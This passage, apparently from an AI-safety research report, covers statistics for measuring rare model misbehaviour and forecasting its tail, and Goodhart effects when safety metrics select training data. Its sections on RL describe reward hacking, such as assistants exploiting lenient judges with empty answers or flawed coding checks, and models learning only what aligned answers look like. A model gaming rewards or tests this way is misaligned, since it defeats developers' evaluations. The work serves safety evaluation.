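The rule assumes that the responses are independent. An evaluator could also get 30,000 responses by sampling 100 for each of 300 prompts. But if the model always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, this test has a 97% chance of missing the problem. Applied to the 300 prompts, the rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of all prompts that trigger misbehaviour every time.

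Errors by the judge model also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses, a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses would raise about ten false alarms for every real case, so people have to check the flagged responses.

Rates this low occur in real models. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant that was about to be trained by RL on mathematics, with a judge model giving the rewards. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a bare claim to be correct. Before RL, 19 of the assistant's 174,760 responses (about 1 in 9,200) were of this kind. Each RL run drew 76,800 responses, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses would have appeared about eight times.

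### Measures of the tail

The simplest tail measure is the probability that a prompt produces the behaviour at least once in k responses:

at least one in k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model shows a behaviour in p = 1% of its responses to a prompt, the probability that the behaviour appears at least once in k = 100 independent samples is 63%. Evaluators calculate this probability for each prompt and then average over the prompts. Capabilities researchers call the same quantity pass@k when the behaviour is a correct answer.

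Drawing exactly k responses and checking whether any of them misbehaves gives a noisy estimate, as the RL guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. It is better to draw a larger number n, count the c responses that misbehave, and work out what share of all possible sets of k would include at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 20 responses misbehave, the estimate for k = 5 is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 45%. The same 20 responses give estimates for every other k up to 20.

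If a classifier grades how bad each response is, the evaluator can instead average the worst grade among k responses. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) did this for five base models, with 25 continuations per prompt. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2's worst continuation averaged 0.51 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. For 48% of these prompts, at least one continuation scored 0.5 or higher, which could happen even if only 2.6% of all continuations did.

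Taking the worst grade also tends to pick out the classifier's mistakes. The classifier's toxicity scores correlated at 0.83 with Gehman and colleagues' judgements of web text, but only at 0.65 with their judgements of text from GPT-2.

An upper quantile shows how often the model misbehaves on its worst prompts. The evaluator estimates the rate of misbehaviour for each prompt and reports the rate that only 1% of prompts exceed.

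These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. In the invented example used for the RL odds calculation, base model A misbehaves half the time on 4% of prompts and almost never on the rest, while B misbehaves 1% of the time on every prompt.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 2% | 1% |
| At least one in 100 responses, averaged over prompts | 4% | 63% |
| Rate on the worst 1% of prompts | 50% | 1% |
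| Average rate after RL | 4% | 60% |

A is the safer starting point for RL, but only the at-least-one measure shows this. In that example, RL multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by 148. When p is small, multiplying the odds by k raises the probability of misbehaviour to about kp, which is also roughly the probability that at least one of k sampled responses contains misbehaviour. The worst-prompt rate is more relevant to whether a user could find a prompt that reliably makes the model misbehave.

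### Forecasting from a small test to heavy use

A test can't directly measure the worst prompt in 100,000 if it contains only 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate it with extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. The forecast then takes four steps:

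1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test. To avoid repeated sampling, most of their experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).

3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.

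4. For n future queries, find the score that one query in n should exceed, which is ψ = −(log n + b) / a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the line passes through a probability of 0.01% for the worst query in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. The two scores are −2.22 and −1.53, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.69, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the probability. The forecast is therefore 10% for the worst query in 10,000 and 32% for the worst in 100,000. An evaluator who had seen nothing above 1% should expect 100,000 queries to include one that succeeds about a third of the time.

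The straight line has some theoretical support, because the maxima of many kinds of data approach a distribution called the Gumbel, whose upper tail is straight when plotted this way. The same line can forecast the share of queries above a chosen threshold. It can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across all the queries:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be large even if no single query is dangerous. With 10,000 queries at 0.01% each, it is 63%.

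Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both for the worst-query forecasts. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

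| Forecast | Line fitted to the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

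Another of their experiments measured something closer to the misaligned-letter rate. They wrote 100,000 system prompts giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When they forecast the highest probability of the misaligned letter on a single question, the average error was 5 percentage points with the line and 12 with the normal distribution. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points when no prompt in the small test had pushed this probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful. When they combined ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. An evaluator could adapt this test to base models by varying the text before each dilemma.

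### What the forecast assumes

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states two assumptions behind the forecast. The line has to stay straight out to the number of queries expected in use, and the small test has to include the kinds of query that will score highest. If one of these kinds makes up 0.3% of queries, a test with 44 queries will probably contain none, while 891 later queries will probably contain at least one. A line fitted to the test then describes only the common kinds and gives too low a forecast.

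Schwarzer and Niekum took real messages from chatbot users that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), estimates for another rare behaviour, severe overuse of computing resources, varied a lot with the choice of prompts. A forecast from ordinary queries would be even less reliable if people adapted their queries to the model's weaknesses.

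Jones and colleagues forecast how one fixed model will respond to more queries. Predicting an assistant's tail from its base model's tail is a further step, because post-training can change the tail's shape. Schwarzer and Niekum changed it on purpose, fine-tuning a small model until the squared error of forecasts of its behaviour on new tasks fell by a factor of about 60. Ordinary post-training doesn't aim for this, but it could still change the shape in either direction. To test whether the predictions hold, an evaluator would make a forecast from each base model, post-train every model with each recipe, and compare the forecasts with the assistants' measured tails.

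### Success within 64 attempts

Research on mathematics provides the closest evidence that tail measures predict the results of RL better than averages do. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned many versions of two models, then trained each version with GRPO. In some experiments they varied the number of SFT examples and passes through them, and in others they varied which examples the models saw, such as the shortest or the longest solutions.

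Before RL, they measured the average success rate over 64 answers to each problem, and used 256 answers to estimate the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with average success after RL, across seven mathematics tests:

| Model | What varied in SFT | Versions | Average success | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Amount and repetition | 16 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
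| Mistral NeMo 12B | Amount and repetition | 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Choice of examples | 17 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Choice of examples | 12 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

A likely reason is that GRPO can only learn from a problem if at least one of the sampled answers is correct. Repeating the same SFT data made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, which raised average success but left less for RL to improve.

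The advantage appears in all four comparisons, though each correlation is imprecise. With ten versions, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.92, and 0.30 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.78. The researchers left out a third model, Qwen3-4B, because most of its versions finished RL with similar scores. They reported the best result from several RL runs, which may favour a measure of what a model can do at its best.

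The larger limitation for validating base-model metrics is that all the starting points were fine-tuned checkpoints of models that were already assistants, so none was a base model. The outcome was also capability, not safety.

Bansal and colleagues found that pretraining checkpoints that solved more problems within a given number of attempts generally did so after RL too. But they only compared scores before and after RL at the same number of attempts, so their results don't show whether a checkpoint's score with 32 attempts predicts performance after RL better than its score with one. Most of their checkpoints also came from different points in the same pretraining run, and almost any measure of progress would rank those correctly.

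Other studies disagree about whether RL can go beyond what repeated sampling finds. For factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL made correct answers much easier to sample, but the advantage over the original model shrank as the number of attempts approached 256, as one would expect if RL mainly makes rare answers common. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite on one category of agent tasks. The base model solved 36% with one attempt and the RL-trained model 34%, but with 64 attempts the RL-trained model solved 81% and the base model 77%. A behaviour that never appears in a base model's samples could therefore still appear after RL.

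### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain mathematically why low average loss doesn't guarantee success later. They study Best-of-N, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can succeed only if good responses are likely enough for one to appear among the N.

Let π be a reference distribution that produces good responses and π̂ the model. The coverage profile is the probability that a response y drawn from π is at least N times less likely under the model:

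Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

The paper proves that when the number of samples is proportional to N, Best-of-N falls short of the reference by an amount proportional to the coverage failure, Cov_N. Low coverage failure is therefore necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work.

The usual measure, KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. An average can be good even when a model does very badly on a small share of prompts. Suppose every prompt has exactly one good response. Model X gives it a probability of 10% on every prompt. Model Y gives it nearly 100% on 95% of prompts, but only two in a billion on the other 5%.

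| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Prompts solved with one attempt | 10% | 95% |
| Prompts solved within 100 attempts | over 99.9% | 95% |

Y has a lower loss than X and does far better with a single attempt, but X does better with 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models to find paths through graphs. KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted success within N attempts better than KL divergence did.

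They also prove that a low divergence limits the coverage failure:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

However, the limit is often too loose to be useful. If the divergence for a whole response is 5 and N = 1,000, the limit guarantees only that Cov_N is below 85%. Divergence also tends to grow with response length, even when coverage doesn't get worse.

The proof covers Best-of-N but not RL. The researchers say the link to methods such as GRPO is less well understood, although they think some form of coverage is necessary there too. An evaluator usually cannot calculate Cov_N because the reference distribution is unknown. Success within k attempts is a practical substitute.

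### Does it apply to unwanted behaviour?

The theory applies only to behaviour that earns a reward, whether or not that behaviour is desirable. If an automatic check accepts a faked result, the fake counts as a good response, and a base model that produces more fakes gives RL more to reinforce. But a measurement on the base model can't show which behaviours will be rewarded.

The experiment by Lyu and colleagues tests this directly. They defined an exploit's exposure as the number of rewarded examples expected per training step:

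exposure = responses per step × rate of the exploit × share the judge accepts

The assistant naturally gave empty answers too rarely for any exploit to take hold in 300 steps, so the researchers first used SFT to make 14 kinds of empty answer more common. They then ran RL against seven judge models. An exploit took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that exploit in 6 runs, and the assistant's own rate alone in only 2. A metric based only on how often a model misbehaves would therefore have missed it in most of these runs.

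No exploit in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step. At 256 responses per step, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has an exposure of at most 0.026, about 75 times lower than that. A short run may therefore not find a rare behaviour, even if it is available to RL. These were small runs with one small assistant, and longer or more varied training may need fewer examples.

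Rarer exploits mattered more as training went on. In three of four later runs with two exploits each, the exploit with lower exposure eventually replaced the other because the judge accepted it more often. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where a faked answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. Evaluators should therefore measure rare behaviours on tasks the model usually fails.

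Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the initial rate of reward hacking doesn't determine when it becomes dominant. They collected 325 RL runs on coding problems with known flaws in the checks, and recorded the first training step at which at least half the responses exploited a flaw. Some models that exploited the flaws more often at the start took longer to reach that point. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem changed the timing.

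Deng and colleagues then built a simulator from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the timing for eight unseen recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The simulator's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true order of the recipes, compared with 0.67 for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. They ranked recipes, not base models, but their results are another reason to combine a tail measure with a description of the recipe.

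A low rate could also keep a behaviour from being trained away. RL can penalise only the responses it samples, so a behaviour that appears eight times in a run will receive at most eight penalties. If the average rate falls to zero after such a run, a developer can't assume that the rare cases are gone.

### The case for averages

Estimating an average rate takes far fewer samples than estimating the rate of a rare behaviour. An evaluator needs about 200 responses from each of two models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate of misbehaviour from a 20% rate. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 responses from each. The worst-prompt rate and the extreme-value forecast are also sensitive to a handful of prompts. A tail measure may therefore predict the outcome less well because it is noisier, and evaluators can use the noise correction to check whether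 that is the reason.

A tail measure also adds information only if models differ in how their misbehaviour is spread across prompts. If each model's rate is the same on every prompt, the model with the higher average is also more likely to misbehave at least once in k responses, so both measures rank the models the same way.

Some averages can predict behaviour well even after RL. In Kang and colleagues' experiments that varied the amount and repetition of SFT data, average loss on held-out solutions had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.90 with success after RL, almost as high as the correlations for success within 64 attempts. The loss didn't work for comparing different SFT datasets, because the held-out solutions resembled some datasets more than others. Lyu and colleagues' exposure score also uses an average rate, which they estimated from 4,000 responses.

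Light SFT probably gives rare behaviours less opportunity to spread because it doesn't select from the model's own responses, so an average may be all a developer needs. This is inferred from how SFT works and hasn't been tested for safety. Not every average will do, however. Among the six models that Tice and colleagues trained on alignment documents, the average misaligned-letter rate predicted no better than guessing, even without RL.

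### Cheaper ways to measure rare behaviour

For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can read the probability of each answer letter directly, so measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes one pass through the model instead of thousands of samples. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of fixed harmful sentences in the same way, but this misses harmful responses with different wording.

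Importance sampling works for free text. The evaluator makes the behaviour more common by altering the model, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the change:

estimated rate = average of [1 if the response is harmful, otherwise 0] × p_original(response) / p_altered(response)

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then corrects for this when estimating how often the original model produces them. A harmful response that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model counts as one thousandth of a case. The paper reports estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimate will be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful response that the original can produce.

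### How many samples to take and what to report

The number of samples needed depends on the lowest rate that would matter. A developer expecting a million uses might care about a rate of 1 in 10,000, while someone choosing between two datasets for light SFT might care only about rates above 1%.

| Rate | Clean responses needed to rule it out | Responses to estimate it to within half its value | Responses per model to distinguish it from twice the rate |
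|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 140 | 200 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 154,000 | 235,000 |

The first two columns of sample sizes use 95% confidence, and the last uses a 5% significance level and 80% power. All assume independent responses, so the evaluator should add prompts before adding more responses per prompt, and calculate intervals by resampling whole prompts.

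A validation should report the average rate and at least one tail measure for every base model. A workable default is 1,000 prompts with 64 responses each, which gives the average rate, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once in 8 or 64 responses, and a rough rate for the worst ten prompts. If none of the 64,000 responses shows the behaviour, the average rate is probably below 1 in 20,000, provided the prompts are similarly likely to trigger it. Otherwise, up to 0.3% of untested prompts could trigger it every time.

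Before seeing any outcomes, the evaluator should choose one measure as the main predictor for each recipe. The average is sensible for light SFT, and the chance of at least one case in 64 samples, a tail measure, is sensible for recipes with long RL. For RL, the evaluator should also record how often the planned reward accepts the behaviour, because neither measure includes that. If the tail measure doesn't predict the behaviour of held-out models better than the average does, the developer can use the average and skip the extra samples.

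## What happens when the metric is used to select training data

Evaluators usually validate a metric on base models that were not selected for their scores on it. If a developer then uses the metric to select training data, only high-scoring data remains, and the metric's relation to behaviour after post-training may not hold for that data. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

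### Picking the best of 20 data mixes

Regressional Goodhart requires nothing more than random error. In its simplest form, the metric M is the true goal G plus noise:

M = G + noise

A data mix with a very high score probably has a high G, but noise has probably also raised its score. A developer who picks the top-scoring mix selects for both high G and favourable noise.

Suppose a developer trains a base model on each of 20 mixes and picks the one with the best score, using a metric that has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. Both are in standard deviations from the average mix, and higher is better. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 will on average be 1.87 above the mean. The expected outcome for that mix is:

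0.8 × 1.87 = 1.49

The developer should therefore expect a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations, not the 1.9 that the metric shows. This is still a large gain, and the developer can predict it by multiplying the gain on the metric by the correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest kind to beat, for much the same reason.

The correction works only if 0.8 is the correlation among the 20 candidates. In the matched suite, the misaligned-letter rate had a rank correlation of 0.79 across all eleven models but −0.14 among the six trained on alignment documents. If the true correlation among the candidates is zero, the expected gain is zero, even though the winner's score looks just as good.

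| Mixes compared | Winner's score on the metric | Expected outcome, correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the noise is normally distributed and the correlation is positive, searching through more mixes always helps a little, but rare, large errors can change this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm.

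Suppose 1 mix in 20 contains many multiple-choice questions with the aligned answers marked. These questions raise a mix's score far above those of mixes without them but don't change how the assistant behaves. There is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 mixes has this flaw, and if one does, a flawed mix will always score highest. The expected gain falls from 1.5 to about 0.7.

### When selection breaks the relation

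Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric outside the range where anyone has tested it. A team might validate the misaligned-letter rate on mixes with up to 1% alignment documents, then find that 20% lowers the rate further. At 20%, the model may have learned that texts about AI dilemmas always end well, and have read much less about everything else. The team has no evidence about how the rate relates to honesty in such a model.

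In causal Goodhart, the developer's intervention breaks the connection between the metric and the outcome. Perhaps careful curation of the data produces both a low misaligned-letter rate and an honest assistant. A developer who lowers the rate by adding practice questions leaves the curation as it was, so the assistant doesn't become more honest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from RLHF. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. In the surrogate paradox, a more serious failure, the intervention improves the metric but makes the outcome worse.

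Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone whose aims differ from the developer's exploits the metric. If a company pays a supplier of synthetic documents according to how far they lower the misaligned-letter rate, the supplier can earn more by imitating the test questions. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A language model that writes the documents could exploit the metric in the same way if the developer trains or selects it based on its documents' scores.

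### Choosing data to match benchmarks

Capabilities research has tested choosing pretraining data to improve performance on particular benchmarks. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 10% of the text. One selection targeted ten standard benchmarks and another targeted 39 different ones. They compared these with DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter for general quality, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens of each selection.

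| How the researchers chose the data | Average score on the 10 benchmarks | Average score on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the 10 | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| General quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model trained on data chosen for the ten benchmarks was the best of the three on those ten and the worst on the others. Leaked test answers probably don't explain the gain, because the researchers targeted only the benchmarks' training questions and removed web text that overlapped with the test questions.

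Selecting data for a single benchmark had larger effects. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on data chosen for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the right continuation of a passage, scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on the MMLU exam, little better than guessing. A model trained on data chosen for MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for models with 3.33 billion parameters. Switching the selection target from seven benchmarks to three others raised accuracy on the three and lowered it on the seven. The gain therefore seems specific to the benchmarks that the text was selected to resemble, since generally better text should have raised accuracy on both sets.

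In these experiments, training on data matched to a test at least taught the model the skill being tested. With a safety test, the model might learn only what a good answer looks like.

A selection score can also measure something other than what its users think. Many developers train a classifier to tell a small set of trusted text from ordinary web text, then keep the web pages that it rates most like the trusted set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier ranks a document x by a ratio:

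(probability of x in the trusted text) / (probability of x in the web text)

Suppose one kind of document makes up 2% of the trusted text and 1% of the web, while another makes up 0.1% of the trusted text and 0.01% of the web. The classifier scores the second kind higher because its ratio of trusted share to web share is 10 instead of 2, even though the first kind is 20 times as common in the trusted text.

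The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but for most of the trusted sets, the models first got better at predicting the trusted text, then worse. With two of the sets, strict filtering left models worse at this than a model trained without any filter. The filter improved accuracy mainly by removing bad text, not by finding text like the trusted set. A safety team that built a filter from examples of well-behaved AI could likewise select text more for being unusual on the web than for resembling those examples.

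### Toxic data that made a better starting point

The 4chan experiment shows that selecting data by a base-model metric can give a worse result. Li and colleagues used an automatic rater to score toxicity from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. On ToxiGen, the base models grew more toxic as the share of 4chan posts rose to 20%, but the steered models were least toxic at 10%.

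| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

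The model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Filtering out the 4chan posts would have improved the base model's ToxiGen score by 8 points but worsened its score after DPO by 11 points.

SFT and DPO are the most relevant treatments for a developer because they change the model's weights, as ordinary post-training does. Li and colleagues tested both on models whose training data contained 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% 4chan text. On ToxiGen, the rank correlation between toxicity before and after treatment was −0.70 for each method. The benefit of including 4chan text was small after SFT (less than 2 points on ToxiGen), so most of the evidence for keeping some toxic text comes from DPO and steering.

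Strong steering also raised the loss on ordinary web text, from 2.62 to 3.23 for the 10% model and from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean one. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison because it left the two models with nearly equal losses (2.65 and 2.63), and the 10% model still did better on both sets of prompts.

Li and colleagues think the added posts gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. They trained probes on the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Average probe accuracy was slightly but significantly higher for the model trained on 25% 4chan text than for the clean one, and more of its heads had very accurate probes. This would help steering, because the method acts on the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

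The explanation is incomplete, because the models' ability to recognise toxic text kept improving as the share of 4chan posts rose, but steered toxicity went back up once that share passed 10%. At some point, the models' stronger tendency to produce toxic text probably outweighs the benefit of a clearer representation of toxicity.

The models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. There were only two training runs for each share of 4chan text, and toxicity was the only harm measured in ordinary use. Adversarial prompts gave weaker evidence. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 10% 4chan text and 46% on the clean one, but with 200 prompts this difference could be due to chance. The best share for a larger model, or for text about deception instead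 of abuse, is unknown.

### Alignment documents in the last 1% of training

Changing when a model is trained on certain data can also improve a metric much more than it improves the outcome. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers when Tice and colleagues trained their unfiltered models on the alignment documents at different points. The final stage made up less than 1% of training. The assistants' rates come from prompts that gave only instructions for answering, with no description of the assistant.

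| When the model read the documents | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Assistant, article questions | Assistant, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Final stage only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |

In the base models, adding the documents at the end worked best, producing a tenth as many misaligned answers as spreading them throughout. After post-training, that advantage was gone, with misalignment rates of 15.2% for adding the documents at the end and 13.2% for spreading them throughout. Choosing the timing by the metric would have done little harm here, since the two rates are close and each version had only one training run. But if the only options had been midtraining and spreading the documents throughout, choosing by the metric would have produced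 an assistant with nearly twice the misalignment rate.

These results don't establish that early documents are better. Among the models with AI discussion filtered out, the final-stage version had the lower rate after post-training under the same prompt (11.9% against 15.6%), but the higher rate when the prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Late insertion also used far fewer tokens of alignment documents, about 500 million instead of 5.5 billion.

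The base-model rates may be very low because the documents were so concentrated. They made up half the text in the final stage, compared with about 1% when spread throughout training, and the researchers tested the base model straight afterwards. SFT then trained the model on about 4 billion tokens, mostly about other things. If recent text has an especially strong influence on a base model's answers, a metric will favour whatever data came last.

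### Documents written from the test questions

Tice and colleagues based their alignment documents on the article questions. A model could learn from these documents which action an AI takes in a particular scenario, and so predict the letter of the right answer, without becoming any more likely to take that action when it has real tools.

The aligned answer is also easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when the researchers told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. They reasonably take this as evidence that the questions are clear, but it also means a model can score well by learning which options sound aligned.

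The textbook questions are a partial check for memorisation, because they had no documents of their own. Documents spread throughout training lowered the base model's rate by 36 points on the article questions and by 34 on the textbook ones, so memorised answers to particular questions explain little of the improvement. The misalignment documents raised the base model's rate on the article questions but not on the textbook ones. A developer who looked only at the article questions would have overestimated how far that change generalised.

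However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and on similar subjects. Good results on the textbook questions could still come from learning a general rule for these dilemmas, such as choosing the option that informs the developers.

Another experiment suggests that similarity to the test matters. Tice and colleagues trained a model on 881 million tokens of fiction with friendly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This improved the metric far less than training on documents based on test scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that the documents' similarity to the test questions may be the main reason, but note that fiction also contains less information about AI behaviour per page. To separate the two explanations, they would need documents with as much of this information per page as the test-based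 ones, on subjects the test doesn't cover.

### Hidden questions and unlike metrics

An evaluator can keep some questions secret from the people and models that prepare the training data. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that a secret metric becomes less secret with repeated use, as people work out what earns a reward. Secret metrics are therefore most useful if evaluators use them once and then replace them, as schools do with exams. Evaluators then need a steady supply of new questions, and outsiders have less chance to check the results. A developer who tries 20 data mixes and keeps the one that does best on the hidden questions has also selected on those questions, even if no one has read them.

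Evaluators can also try to defeat the metric before anyone relies on it. In a later version, *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim calls this "pre-gaming". An evaluator could take an existing base model and add a final training stage of multiple-choice dilemmas with the aligned answers marked. For a model the size of those in the matched suite, this would cost only about $400, including SFT and DPO. If the misaligned-letter rate falls sharply but the assistant still lies about broken code, the evaluator knows how to recognise suspicious data.

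Using several metrics makes each one harder to exploit if they fail in different ways. If each metric has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome and their errors are independent, the average of two has a correlation of 0.88 and the average of four 0.94. If their errors are identical, the correlation stays at 0.8. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects to get a fuller picture of learning, but this doesn't stop students who cheat on every test. Four wordings of the same dilemmas have a similar weakness, so a misaligned-letter rate, a harmful-completion rate and a probe are a better combination.

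Mizrahi and colleagues chose training data by its similarity to target benchmarks and found that a more diverse set of targets helped. Scores on the ten held-out benchmarks barely changed as the number of targets rose from one to five, then improved steadily as it rose to 39. No one has that many independent safety metrics for base models. Different kinds of metrics will also give conflicting results, as completions and probes did in the 4chan experiment, so the developer has to decide in advance how to weigh them.

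### Selecting less strictly

A developer can reduce the selection pressure on a metric by using it to rule out bad data instead of to find the best. At a correlation of 0.8, choosing at random from the better-scoring half of the mixes gives an expected gain of 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 from taking the top one of 20. But it avoids the extreme scores, where the relation is least certain.

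Post-training a shortlist is usually a better compromise. Suppose the developer post-trains the five mixes with the best scores, then picks the assistant with the best measured behaviour. If the behaviour can be measured accurately, the expected gain is about 1.8, close to the 1.87 from post-training all 20. Even if the metric is useless for these candidates, the best of five arbitrary mixes has an expected gain of 1.16, whereas choosing by the metric alone would have an expected gain of zero. This takes five rounds of post-training and testing instead of one.

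People start to treat fixed thresholds as targets. Manheim cites limits on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. A rule that the misaligned-letter rate must be below 10% could similarly encourage data teams to make small changes to a data mix until it scores 9.9%.

How strict the filter should be can also change with model size. Mizrahi and colleagues found that keeping the top 3% of text worked best at 10²⁰ training operations, but estimated that keeping the top 30% would work best at 10²³. A developer who tunes a filter on small models may therefore select too strictly for a large one.

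### Retesting on the models that the metric selected

A developer who uses a metric regularly should check that it still works on the models they chose with it. The correlation among those models will be lower even if nothing has gone wrong, because selection leaves them with similar scores. A correlation of 0.8 across all candidates becomes about 0.53 among the top-scoring fifth, so a correlation of 0.5 in that group is not by itself a sign that the metric has stopped working.

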